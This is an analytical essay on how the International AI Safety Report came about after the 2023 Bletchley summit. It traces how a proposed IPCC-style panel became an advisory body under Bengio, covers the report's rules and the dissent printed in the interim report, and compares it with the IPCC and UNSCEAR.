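The declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), doesn't mention a report or a panel. Its closest commitment is to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". Researchers in such a network would presumably do new studies, whereas Britain's panel would only summarise existing ones. The countries did put "a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks on their agenda, and a synthesis would serve that aim. But the declaration uses the phrase "existing international fora" four times, so a government that disliked new institutions could sign it comfortably.

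The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the chair's statement, sets out the design of the report. Britain had commissioned Bengio to chair it, supported by a group of leading AI academics. An Expert Advisory Panel of representatives from the countries at the summit and other partner countries would advise, and Britain would provide the secretariat. The report was due before the next summit and was meant to complement the work of other bodies, including the Global Partnership on AI, which was what remained of the Canadian-French plan for a panel.

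The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) repeats most of this more briefly. It adds that the commission came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and that Bengio would chair the report's "writing group". The fourth text, Sunak's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), describes something closer to the previous week's proposal.

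| | Declaration | Chair's statement | Chair's summary | Sunak's closing speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it announces | A research network | A report | A report | A panel that publishes a report |
| Who writes | Not covered | Bengio and a group of academics | A writing group under Bengio | The panel, with Bengio chairing "the production" |
| Who nominates | Not covered | Not stated, but countries have representatives on the advisory panel | Not stated, but countries have representatives on the advisory panel | Every country nominates experts |
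| Who commissions | Not covered | Britain | DSIT | Not stated |
| Scope | Frontier AI safety | Risks and capabilities of frontier AI, "narrowly defined" | Risks and capabilities of frontier AI | "AI Science", with no stated limit |
| Policy recommendations | Not covered | Not allowed | Not stated | Not stated |
| After the first report | Countries keep their shared understanding up to date | The same aim, but no promise of a second report | Not stated | More reports implied by the word "inaugural" |

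### From authors to advisers

The plan on 26 October was for experts nominated by countries to publish the report. By 2 November, the plan was for them to advise the people writing it. Governments could still send someone to comment on the drafts, but they could no longer nominate the authors, a power they have at the IPCC. The chair's statement doesn't explain who would choose the academics in the writing group. It also calls the panel's members "representatives" of countries, which could mean officials or scientists, whereas Sunak spoke of experts.

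Sunak did not mention the change in his closing speech. He recalled that he had proposed "a truly global expert panel to publish a State of AI Science report" and said, "Today, at this summit, the whole international community has agreed." But under the statement his own government published that day, the panel would not publish anything, and only 29 countries and the European Union had agreed to the plan.

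Sunak may have been using "panel" loosely to mean the writers and advisers together, as others have since. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio recalled that 30 countries "decided to create this panel inspired by the IPCC". Quartz reported that Sunak had announced the expert panel, with Bengio chairing its first report. Hemmadi (2023) described the arrangement more accurately in *Montreal's Bengio to lead international effort to study frontier AI*, published by the Canadian business site The Logic. The article said that Bengio would "hold the pen" and that a panel of delegates would advise him, but it also described the initiative as based on the IPCC. Readers of the news coverage could easily have concluded that Britain had obtained the panel it asked for.

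Sunak also claimed the support of António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who spoke at the summit. In *Secretary-General's Statement at the UK AI Safety Summit*, Guterres (2023) warned of a wide and growing gap between AI and its governance and said that the risks demanded "new solutions" but not "new principles". He had a practical reason to favour the report, because the UN had just set up its own advisory body on AI and Sunak expected the report to inform that body's recommendations, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with Secretary-General of the United Nations António Guterres* (2023). But Guterres's support did not commit the UN's member states, most of which were not at Bletchley.

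### What the countries promised

The British texts describe what the other governments did in different ways. In the chair's statement, they "agreed to support the development" of the report. In the chair's summary, all the countries present "welcomed the UK's initiative", and their digital ministers were "pleased to commit to working together" on it. The UK government's closing press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, goes further and says the countries agreed that Bengio would lead the work. A week later, ministers again used "welcomed" in their account to the UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

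"Welcomed" is the weakest of these, because a country can welcome someone else's initiative without promising to do anything about it. "Agreed to support" is a little stronger, but the statement doesn't specify whether the support would be money, staff, information or just goodwill. The ministers' commitment to work together is the strongest, but it is just as vague about what the work would be. The only specific promise is in Sunak's speech, where he said every country had committed to nominate experts. The texts contain no promise to pay for the report, accept its findings, act on them or back a second edition.

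The governments at Bletchley risked very little by agreeing to welcome the report, because nobody had written it yet and most of the governments had not taken a position on its subject. Governments do sometimes refuse to welcome a scientific report, as four did with the IPCC's special report of 2018, but those four already knew what was in it.

China's agreement is harder to trace. The chair's statement lists China among the countries represented, and the chair's summary dates the agreement on the report to 2 November. But Quartz reported that China did not attend that day's meetings, which Britain had said were for a small group of countries "with shared values". China may have agreed on the first day or through officials beforehand. The British government published nothing that settles the matter.

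Most of the governments went on to nominate experts. Bengio (2024), in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, counted 32 nominated experts, from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. In the same post, Bengio described the report as part of "an international mandate" that followed "a resolution taken by 30 countries". Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, similarly wrote that the nations at Bletchley had "mandated" the series. The texts of 2023 don't support this wording. It suggests that the countries jointly created the report and gave it its authority, but Britain commissioned it and the others said they were in favour.

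The countries had an even smaller role in what followed the first edition. Pouget and colleagues describe the initial mandate as lasting one year. Shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, the UK government announced that it would keep providing the secretariat until the report had "a suitable long-term international home", and that Bengio would stay on as chair for 2025. Sunak's word "inaugural" turned out to be right, but in November 2023 there was no agreed plan for later editions.

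### How many countries

People usually say that 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, as the Australian Government's *Official photo of global leaders at the AI Safety Summit* does. The chair's statement on the report lists the EU and 29 countries, the same 28 plus Mexico.

The two lists differed from the start. Mexico appears in the UK government's original PDF of the statement but not in a copy of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) dated 1 November. Mexico may have been represented only on the second day, or its officials may have had authority to support a report but not to sign a declaration. Sunak's remark that "every single nation represented at this summit" had signed the declaration does not fit his own government's list.

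The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, dated 31 October, names 27 foreign governments, or 28 with Britain. The declaration originally had 28 countries too, but with Chile in place of New Zealand. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024, so 29 countries and the EU now back it. The statement on the report has the same total, but includes Mexico instead of New Zealand.

Other totals come from counting different things. Hemmadi's "29 governments" are the declaration's 28 countries plus the EU. Bengio's figure of 30 countries matches the later membership of the advisory panel, and he seems to have mistakenly applied it to the summit. The UK government also wrote in 2025 that "30 nations" had agreed to the report at Bletchley, which could be the same mistake or could count the EU as a nation. The best figure for the November 2023 agreement is 29 countries and the EU.

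### The choice of Bengio

Bengio had won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, and had helped lay the foundations of deep learning, the method behind systems such as ChatGPT. In the press release, the government called him the most-cited computer scientist in the world and said he was "uniquely placed" to lead the report, partly because he was already advising both Britain and the UN.

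The UN role was a seat on the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, which Guterres had created that August, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio appointed Member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board* (2023). Its seven outside scholars sit alongside the chief scientists of UN agencies and advise Guterres and senior UN managers on science and technology in general. The board is different from the UN advisory body on AI that the report was supposed to inform. The seat gave Bengio some international standing but no authority to speak for the UN, and the UN did not choose him to chair the report.

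Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal in Canada and the scientific director of Mila, the AI research institute he founded. Having a foreign chair made the report look less like a British government document, but Bengio did have ties to the Canadian government. He co-chaired the advisory council on AI of François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, and had urged Canadian lawmakers to pass the government's AI bill. Champagne cited Bengio's selection as an example of Canada's leadership on AI.

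His connection with the British government was closer. In the week after Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute, Michelle Donelan, the cabinet minister in charge of DSIT, spoke in London about Britain's AI taskforce, which was about to become the institute. She said in *Science and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan's speech at Guildhall* that the taskforce had in recent months recruited Bengio and the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, among others, to guide its work. Bengio had also reviewed the government's discussion paper for the summit. British officials had been dealing with him for months by the time they needed a chair.

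The public record contains little more than that about how Britain approached him. Sunak said that Bengio had "agreed" to chair the report, and in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK* Bengio was "honoured to have been appointed by the UK Government". In a UK government press release of May 2024, Donelan wrote "When I commissioned Professor Bengio". According to these accounts, Britain made the appointment, but they don't include when it made the offer, whether it considered anybody else, or whether it consulted other countries before the summit. The press release's claim that countries "agreed" Bengio would lead may mean only that nobody objected.

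### An advocate in charge of a neutral report

Bengio had spent much of 2023 warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. In the spring he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful systems. He then signed a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", which Sunak quoted in full in his speech of 26 October. In June he argued in a public debate that AI research poses an existential threat. *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023) reports that he signed two more letters on AI risk in the run-up to the summit.

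Many of Bengio's peers thought he was wrong. Yann LeCun of Meta, often named with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as a founder of deep learning, rejected both their warnings and the policies they drew from them. Richard Sutton, another pioneer of the field, told Brownell that he had refused Bengio's request to sign the letter calling for a pause. Sutton had read several of the books behind the movement and found their scenarios implausible. "Yoshua and Geoff have gone to the side of fear," he said. Others thought talk of extinction drew attention away from discrimination and job losses, or would lead to rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow.

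None of these critics was objecting to Bengio's appointment itself, but someone could object that a synthesis has to weigh mixed evidence, and he had already said publicly which way he thought it pointed. As chair, he also had the final say over the text. He held views on policy as well as on risk. The day after the summit closed, he said in an interview that AI companies should have to prove to independent scientists that their systems are safe before they could get a licence. A chair who advocates licensing raises much the same worry that led Suleyman and Schmidt to keep their panel out of policy, even if the report itself makes no recommendations.

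One answer is that Britain could hardly have found a chair of similar stature without known opinions. Hinton, LeCun and Sutton had all taken sides in public too, and the people who agreed with Bengio would have made the same complaint about LeCun. A less famous scientist might have had fewer opinions on record, but ministers would have given the report less attention. Bengio's warnings could even be an advantage in one respect, because if a report under his name found that the evidence for some danger was weak, nobody could blame that finding on complacency.

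Bengio was not writing alone, which is a better answer to his critics. Bengio (2024) lists 26 senior advisers "with a wide diversity of views and backgrounds" in addition to the nominated experts, and says that the interim report of May 2024 sets out where scientists disagree. The interim report also covers bias, job losses and environmental damage, harms that his critics said he was neglecting. Pouget and colleagues judged it "sober yet prudent", although Ireland's nominee thought its tone too negative. This is decent evidence that his opinions didn't dominate the first version, though it can't show what a different chair would have written.

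Bengio has kept campaigning but tries to separate this from his role as the report's chair, though the report's readers may not make that distinction. In *Yoshua Bengio*, a 2026 interview with Transformer, he spoke as a researcher, not as chair, about his hopes for an international agreement on AI.

### Six months, and the fear of lobbying

The interview in which Bengio called for licences took place in London on 3 November. Hemmadi (2023), in *Bengio backs creation of Canadian AI safety institute*, describes his task as a "six-month sprint", because South Korea was due to co-host a small online summit within that time. The chair's statement had set no date except "ahead of the next AI Safety Summit", so the report's deadline depended on the summit schedule, not on how long it would take to review the science.

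Bengio planned to consult specialists in ethics, national security, biosafety, chemical weapons and the social and political sciences as well as AI. He said some of the questions were about technology's effect on society, and computer scientists can't answer those by themselves. He also thought there was more research to review than before, since the number of papers on AI safety and governance was rising fast. That would ease the concern he and his co-authors had raised in July about a shortage of research, although papers written quickly on a new subject are not equivalent to decades of published work.

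Oil-producing and other resource-rich countries, along with resource companies, have reportedly lobbied the IPCC to soften its reports' conclusions. In the same interview, Bengio told Hemmadi he was worried that his own work could come under similar pressure, but thought the tight timeline could limit the interference.

This argument has some merit, because a lobbyist who has six months to find out who is writing a report, get hold of a draft and persuade a government to complain has much less chance than one who has six years. But a short deadline also gives honest reviewers less time to catch mistakes or point out missing studies. It also protects a single report better than a series, because by the second edition companies and governments know where to apply pressure. The chair's statement made no provision for an approval session, where a government could have held out for weaker wording.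 That was probably the larger protection, though Hemmadi's article does not mention it.

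## The rules of the Report and their first test

On 1 February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, the British government published rules for the report and named the members of its advisory panel. It also renamed the "State of the Science" Report the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety. The summit texts had left open who would choose the authors and what would happen if a government disliked the text. Under the new rules, Bengio would choose the authors and decide how to handle governments' objections, and there would be no approval session.

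### The chair, the writers and the advisers

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules in 33 paragraphs. The chair has "ultimate responsibility" for the report and makes the final decisions on its scope, the membership of the writing group, and its content, including the wording of the published version. Nobody at the IPCC has comparable power. The IPCC's chair leads the team that writes the Synthesis Report, but under the procedures of the IPCC (2013) the Bureau has to agree who is on that team, and governments then review its draft.

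The chair appoints a writing group to draft the report and a group of senior advisers to guide the writers. Members of both groups share the credit. The rules call for a range of backgrounds and expertise but set no quotas, whereas an IPCC author team should normally include at least two people from developing countries.

Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN each nominated one of its 32 members. The thirty countries were the 29 in the chair's statement from Bletchley plus New Zealand. The panel gives feedback on drafts and must meet at least twice while each report is being prepared, with Bengio presiding. The rules guarantee members no minimum time to read a draft, whereas governments reviewing an IPCC draft normally get at least eight weeks.

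Under the rules, each government chooses its own nominee, and Bengio cannot reject anyone. Governments evidently felt free to look beyond academia. China chose Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but the United States chose Saif Khan, an official at the Department of Commerce, and Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony.

In *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, the UK government press release that accompanied the rules, Bengio said that the Bletchley countries would "all have a hand in its writing". This overstated their role, since their nominees could comment on the drafts but people Bengio had appointed would write them.

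### Sources, recommendations and timing

According to the same press release, the principles drew on good practice in "similar initiatives such as those of the IPCC". The rules about content resemble the IPCC's most closely. Reports should cover the evidence comprehensively, acknowledge its limits, and make clear where experts agree, and where and why they don't. They must be neutral on policy and make no recommendations, which repeats the ban in the chair's statement and is close to the IPCC's rule. The writers interpreted the ban strictly in the first edition, where they discussed technical ways of reducing risks but left out policy measures.

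The rules allow sources that are not peer-reviewed because the field is moving fast. A report limited to peer-reviewed papers would mostly describe old models. The IPCC also accepts some such sources, but its authors should rely on peer-reviewed literature as far as possible and justify any use of unpublished work. The British rules require only "high-quality sources" and don't define the term. The first edition later listed six criteria, including a clear account of methods and a fair discussion of objections. Another was influence among scientists, which is little help in judging very recent papers.

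The rules call for an open process but, unlike the IPCC's, don't require anyone to publish the panel's comments or the writers' replies. Outsiders can read any dissent that remains at the end, but not which objections led Bengio to change the text or which ones the members dropped.

The plan was to publish one report in two versions, in the second and fourth quarters of 2024, to fit the summits due in South Korea and France. The rules on the chair, the panel and dissent covered only those two versions and were to be reviewed before any further report.

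### What happens to an objection

According to one sentence in the first edition, some experts believe that current efforts to develop autonomous general-purpose AI could lead to loss of control if they succeed. Loss of control means that people can no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even if the systems are clearly causing harm. Suppose a government with a large AI industry wants the sentence about loss of control removed because its officials think the evidence is too thin for such an alarming claim.

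If the sentence were in an IPCC summary for policymakers, the government could object to it in writing twice before the approval session, and its delegate would object again at the session. The authors would defend the sentence with evidence from the underlying chapter, or perhaps offer to add that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control. If that wasn't enough, a few unhappy delegations would go into a huddle, while a larger number would need a contact group. De Pryck's flowchart of the process shows three possible outcomes: delegates agree on a wording, they delete the sentence, or the IPCC records their disagreement.

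The objecting government can refuse to accept the sentence as it stands, but it can't get the sentence deleted unless the other governments agree. Any new wording has to be consistent with the chapter, and the IPCC (2024) relies on the authors at the session to ensure this. If the governments still disagree, the principles of the IPCC (2013) entitle the objecting government to have its view recorded, in the document itself if the disagreement is scientific, or in the report of the meeting if it concerns policy or procedure. The government might well prefer the report of the meeting, since De Pryck finds that delegates don't like to see their countries named in the summary.

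After the session, the authors may still change the chapter to keep it consistent with the summary, so a government that gets a sentence in the summary softened may end up softening the chapter too.

For the Report, the government has to object through its nominee, who can raise the matter at a panel meeting or in comments on a draft. Bengio and the secretariat then try to find wording that all the members accept. A reasonable objection might well produce the same added clause about current systems as it would at the IPCC. But if the nominee still wants the sentence removed, Bengio decides. If he keeps it, it stays in the near-final draft sent to the panel, and the nominee's last option is to have a dissent printed in a footnote or an appendix.

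Formally, Bengio could keep the sentence even if all 32 members wanted it removed, and print their dissents. A government could not hold up publication, but it would have some informal power because it could threaten to withdraw its nominee, and it would be hard to call the Report international without nominees.

A government that accepts a sentence at the IPCC, even by staying silent, will find it awkward to dispute that sentence later, whereas a nominee's silence about the Report doesn't commit their government to anything. The first edition carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any of the governments that supported it. Including the chair is odd, since he has the last word on all of the text. Bengio can therefore print a blunter sentence than the IPCC could get through an approval session, but nobody can hold a government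 to it.

### The interim report of May 2024

The first edition, known as the interim report, came out on 17 May 2024 (techUK, *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report*), a few days before the Seoul summit. *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) counts 75 contributing experts, including the nominees of 30 countries, the EU and the UN. Most of the 75 did not write the report, since the panel's 32 members and the 26 senior advisers make up more than three-quarters of the total. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center led the sixteen-member writing group, which worked with a scientific lead, Sören Mindermann of Mila.

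Bengio limited the scope to general-purpose AI and concentrated on systems at least as capable as the best then available, such as GPT-4 Turbo. This was close to what the British government had called frontier AI. The interim report left out military uses, such as autonomous weapons, and the risks of systems built for a single task. It excluded input from private companies to avoid conflicts of interest, although Japan's nominee to the panel was a Sony executive.

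On many of the large questions, the Report described the disagreement among scientists without trying to settle it. It often avoided confident views, explaining that a consensus on the risks was still forming. It found broad agreement that the AI systems of 2024 lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control. Scientists disagreed about how plausible loss of control was in future, when it might happen and how hard it would be to prevent.

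The rules also required the writers to explain why experts disagreed, which they did in places. Some experts expected AI to advance slowly and others expected extremely rapid progress. The writers traced much of this to disagreement over whether developers could overcome problems such as unreliability by using more computing power and data and refining existing methods, or would need new breakthroughs. They thought disagreements about risk often came from different expectations about how fast AI would advance, what society would do to limit the dangers, and whether those measures would work.

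This was an improvement on the vague "many experts" in the British discussion paper of October 2023. A minister who reads that two scientists disagree because one expects governments to act in time at least knows what the argument is about. But unlike IPCC reports, the interim report didn't use defined terms for degrees of certainty, and "some experts" could still mean a handful of people or half the field. In a note at the end, Bengio wrote that the next edition should sometimes be more explicit about how convincing particular studies were.

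### Ireland's dissent

The interim report has a short section called "Differing views" just before the glossary. It contains two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, who was deputy director general of the research funder Science Foundation Ireland.

In the first, Seoighe objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". He acknowledged that the report describes the future of AI as undecided. But he thought its language could suggest that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

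In the second, Seoighe asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the information people rely on. He wanted them to cover both the social and technical sides of these effects, and the range of regulatory approaches that could reduce the risks. He also wanted them to include human rights assessments, which can identify problems before anyone builds or deploys a system, and called their absence a "significant omission".

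Neither note disputes a finding. The request to cover regulation comes close to asking for recommendations, which are banned, though writers can describe what regulators might do without recommending any of it. Seoighe saw value in the project. In an interview before publication, Business Post's *UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety*, he called the report crucial to avoiding a late scramble to regulate AI. The notes may not represent the Irish government's position. According to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), Seoighe saw himself as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts, so he may have been passing on their concerns.

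This was a mild first test of the rules. Bengio printed criticism of his own report, as the rules required, but he didn't have to overrule a powerful government on a matter of fact. The other 31 members had no dissent printed. Bengio thanked the panel for helping to shape the scope and for commenting on the full draft, so earlier changes may have satisfied those members. Some may have thought a printed dissent wasn't worth the effort. The report's cautious wording probably also limited dissent, because it is hard to object to a statement that experts disagree.

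### Changes to the rules

When the interim report came out, the government expected the final version by the end of 2024, according to the UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight in first ever independent*. It appeared on 29 January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report*. The writers had finished on 5 December, and OpenAI had since released test results for a new model, o3. In a chair's note added to the report, Bengio (2025) wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, himself included, had thought out of reach until recently. The IPCC could not have added such a note, because after it accepts a report, its procedures allow only minor corrections and changes that keep the chapters consistent with the summary.

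The British government doesn't seem to have changed the written rules. The web page that carries them, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), recorded only one update up to July 2025, which was a new list of panel members. Taken literally, the rules on the chair, the panel and dissent expired with the January 2025 edition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe much the same arrangement for the next edition, in February 2026: a writing team under the chair with full discretion over the content, and no policy recommendations.

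DSIT's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the rules as "agreed by the Chair and Expert Advisory Panel". The rules don't mention the panel's agreement, and the government published them on the day it announced the panel. But if DSIT is right, the panel members, who were nominated by governments, accepted that Bengio could overrule them.

Working practice has changed more than the written rules. After excluding companies from the interim report, Bengio invited them and civil society groups to submit evidence for the next edition. Fourteen companies reviewed the 2025 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and China's Zhipu. Eighteen reviewed the 2026 edition, this time including OpenAI. DSIT states both that industry and governments had no influence over the content in 2025 and that the writers included reviewers' feedback where needed, which is consistent only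 if "influence" means something like control.

The panel's role now sounds more modest. Under the 2024 rules, Bengio was to seek consensus among its members. In the 2026 edition, the panel reviewed a consolidated draft, as did the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups, and it "provided technical feedback only". *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), a shorter report published between the two editions, had already used the same phrase. The wording may be meant to reassure governments that having a nominee on the panel doesn't commit them to anything.

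Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 edition lists a section of differing views in its contents, but there may be dissent in footnotes, which the rules also allow. Seoighe may have had some effect on the tone. The 2025 edition has a new passage near the beginning which says that in most applications AI helps people and organisations to be more effective, but no document connects the passage with his complaint. In 2026, the writers narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage as separate topics, although Seoighe had asked for wider coverage of AI's effects on society.

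### Changes to the panel

The rules call for a review of the panel's membership after each summit, but no country outside the original thirty has joined. The only new seat went to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which was on the panel by January 2025.

Several governments have changed their nominees. Britain first chose Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, and then Chris Johnson, who held the equivalent post at DSIT, the department that commissioned the Report. The list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* shows that by July 2025 the United States had replaced Khan with Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, and the seats of Australia and the Philippines were vacant. Australia later nominated Liming Zhu of CSIRO, its national science agency.

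The same list includes a task for members that is not in the 2024 rules, which is to "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". This might be awkward for a member who had just published a dissent.

The 2026 edition lists 29 countries, all of the original 30 except the United States. With the EU, the OECD and the UN, that makes 32 nominees, as many as in 2024. The November 2025 update counted 30 countries, so the United States probably left the panel in the few months before publication, unless the update repeated an old figure.

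## Why the panel model was dropped

On 26 October 2023, Sunak proposed a panel of experts, nominated by countries, who would publish the Report. A week later, the plan was for these experts to advise the people writing it. The summit texts don't explain the change, and the people most likely to know the reason seem to have said very little about it since.

### What the people involved have said

In his closing speech, Sunak spoke as if the panel had been agreed, so he had no change to explain. A week later, the government described the new design in a statement to the UK Parliament without mentioning the earlier plan. Bengio has called the Report "inspired by" the IPCC and described the nominees as a panel, but he did not mention a change of plan either. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's AI taskforce, and Jonathan Black, Sunak's other representative for the summit, don't seem to have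 discussed the change in public.

Clifford came closest to an explanation on 8 November, when he told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that officials were "slightly careful" about comparing the Report to the IPCC because there were "obviously ways in which it does not fit" (*Oral evidence*, 2023). He didn't say what those ways were, and nobody asked him to.

One MP, Aaron Bell, asked who would be in the writing group. Clifford answered that the group was effectively a small secretariat, which would "physically type the report", and that the scientific expertise would come from the panel that countries nominated. His answer is close to Sunak's proposal of 26 October but does not match the chair's statement of 2 November, in which leading academics support Bengio and the panel advises. It was Clifford's last week in the job, and he may have been unsure of the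 details. But the division of labour may also have been unsettled. In that case, the nominees did not definitely lose their role as authors until the government published its rules in February 2024, and there may never have been one decision at Bletchley to drop the panel.

Most explanations for the change don't fit its timing well. When Sunak proposed the panel on 26 October, Britain already expected another meeting within about six months, and knew that governments might pressure their nominees and that the United States and China were rivals. These circumstances can explain why a report was attractive, but not why the plan changed within a week, unless someone had only just worked out what they meant in practice.

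### Models between the IPCC and a single report

Britain had more options than a copy of the IPCC or a single report. Many bodies for establishing scientific consensus have existed, some much less formal than others (United Nations University, 2025).

The UN committee on atomic radiation, UNSCEAR, is probably the most useful comparison. According to Pouget and colleagues, governments supply data, commission reports and review the drafts, but do not approve them. The UN General Assembly passes resolutions acknowledging the committee's work, which gives the reports some political standing without letting delegates negotiate the wording.

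The biodiversity panel, IPBES, is closer to the IPCC, but more flexible. Governments approve its summaries and help decide the scope of each assessment. Its working groups form and dissolve as needed, whereas the IPCC's are fixed. Its authors can use government reports and other work that has not been peer reviewed. Accepting such work would have suited AI, where much important research appears outside journals. According to Pouget and colleagues, the flexibility has made IPBES somewhat less consistent and less relevant to policy.

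Pouget and colleagues think the UNSCEAR model would work less well for AI. Radiation science is fairly stable, and the committee avoids safety standards and the economic benefits of nuclear technology. It also has only 31 member countries, whereas they think AI needs global attention. The last point matters less for Bletchley, where 29 countries and the EU agreed to support the Report.

The Report resembles UNSCEAR in that governments' nominees review the drafts but can't block them. Unlike UNSCEAR, it has no permanent mandate and no equivalent of the General Assembly's resolutions. Nobody in the British government had publicly proposed an approval session, so the question is why Britain did not set up a lighter standing body like UNSCEAR.

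### The six-month deadline

Speed is the reason with the most direct testimony behind it. Bell asked Clifford whether the Report would be out of date immediately, given how long 28 people take to agree on anything. Clifford replied that this concern was why the next summit would be held after six months instead of twelve. He also said Britain had wanted Bengio partly because Bengio "saw the urgency" and felt able to commit to finishing in time. Clifford expected the next generation of models in the summer of 2024 and hoped the Report would describe the state of the science just before they came out.

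Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, also saw the need to work quickly. He thought the Report could play a role similar to the IPCC's, and in comments the University of Oxford (2023) published the day after the summit, he called producing findings faster than the IPCC "a key to success".

Nominations also took time. The government announced the panel's members on 1 February 2024, and the interim report came out on 17 May. If the nominees had been the authors, starting on the day of the announcement, they would have had fifteen weeks to plan, write and publish it. The chair picked his own writers instead, so he did not have to wait for thirty governments to nominate them.

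Still, Clifford was explaining why Britain chose Bengio and why the summit came early, which is a slightly different question from why the nominees became advisers. A week before Sunak's speech, Bloomberg had reported on plans for meetings every six months, so the deadline was not a surprise. It also applied only to the first edition. Bengio's team could have written that one while the countries set up a panel to take over afterwards. A DSIT timetable from late October showing that nominated authors could not finish by May would strongly support this explanation for the first edition, but it would not explain why nobody planned a panel for the second.

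### Protecting the authors from governments

Britain may have wanted to keep governments out of the drafting. Ho and colleagues had recommended a buffer between experts and policymakers, and Suleyman and Schmidt had asked for an "independent, expert-led body". The day after the summit, Bengio told an interviewer he was worried about lobbying. The UK government called the Report "independent" in the chair's statement.

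Later writers have described the problem in similar terms. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* calls line-by-line approval the IPCC's "sharpest independence problem". The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that too much government involvement can damage a scientific body's credibility, while complete isolation can make its findings irrelevant to policymakers. Letting Bengio choose the writers and governments choose people to comment on the drafts looks like a reasonable compromise.

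Clifford, however, gave MPs a different reason for wanting experts from outside government: "it means that all 28 countries can participate in an equal way". He presumably meant that few governments employed anyone who could assess frontier AI, but most countries could find a suitable academic. The only outside pressure he mentioned when discussing this was commercial. Britain had asked countries not to nominate people with big commercial interests, though Japan still chose an executive at Sony.

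A wish for independence would also be a poor reason to avoid a standing body, since UNSCEAR is one and has published reports for decades without government approval. That wish could explain why Bengio got control of the text, though he may have asked for control before accepting the job. Clifford called it an achievement "to persuade" him, which suggests some discussion of terms, but nobody has said what they were. Bengio's letter of appointment or his correspondence with Hogarth might show whether he set conditions. According to Mian, officials got to know Bengio through Hogarth's advisory board.

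### Reluctance to create an institution

Clifford had said in early October that Britain was not aiming for a single new institution, though he was talking about testing models. The arrangements for the Report are consistent with a wider reluctance to create one. He expected a small secretariat inside DSIT, and the summit texts contain no budget, permanent membership or promise of a second edition.

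But the government was willing to create new institutions, as it launched the AI Safety Institute in the same week. Mian told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that the government would maintain that level of funding until the end of the decade. A panel of scientists with a small staff would probably have cost much less. However, Britain would have had to negotiate with other governments over the panel's membership and money, whereas it could run the institute by itself.

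Some of those governments favoured a new body. The South Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, called for an international AI organisation under the UN in a speech on the first day of the summit, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS. Clifford told MPs that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had called for something in the style of the IPCC and had welcomed the Report as a step in line with that. Britain therefore had at least two possible partners, including South Korea, which was about to co-host the next summit, although the UN organisation Lee proposed might have done much more than review the science.

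The best confirmation that the government rejected a standing panel would be an official's advice to ministers that considered one and recommended against it. Without such a paper, it is difficult to tell whether the government rejected the panel or never designed one.

### The UN's advisory body

António Guterres announced the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023, the same day Sunak proposed the panel. Officials in London had probably known for some time that it was coming, but the announcement came in the week when the British plan changed. Two international groups of AI experts, one of them created by a summit to which most countries were not invited, could easily have looked like rivals. Britain also wanted Guterres's support.

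The chair's statement promises that the Report will inform the UN's new advisory body. This would have reassured the UN, because a report that supplies evidence to a UN body is less of a rival than a permanent panel with its own members and a claim to speak for the world's scientists.

The two groups had different jobs, though. Guterres wanted advice on how to govern AI, while Britain wanted a summary of the science without recommendations. Pouget and colleagues note that the advisory body's interim report recommended something similar to a UN scientific panel on AI, so its members evidently saw room for both. In his closing speech, Sunak also claimed Guterres's support for the panel itself, which would have been odd if the UN had just asked him to drop it.

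Clifford, however, told MPs that one of Britain's concerns about relying on the advisory body for the next summit was that "these things traditionally take a long time". That is a reason for Britain to go ahead without waiting for the UN, and it fits better with the six-month deadline than with deference to Guterres. A record of UN officials asking Britain not to create anything permanent would make deference a more likely explanation. The British account of Sunak's meeting with Guterres contains no such request, but governments tend to leave such requests out of press releases.

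### The United States and China

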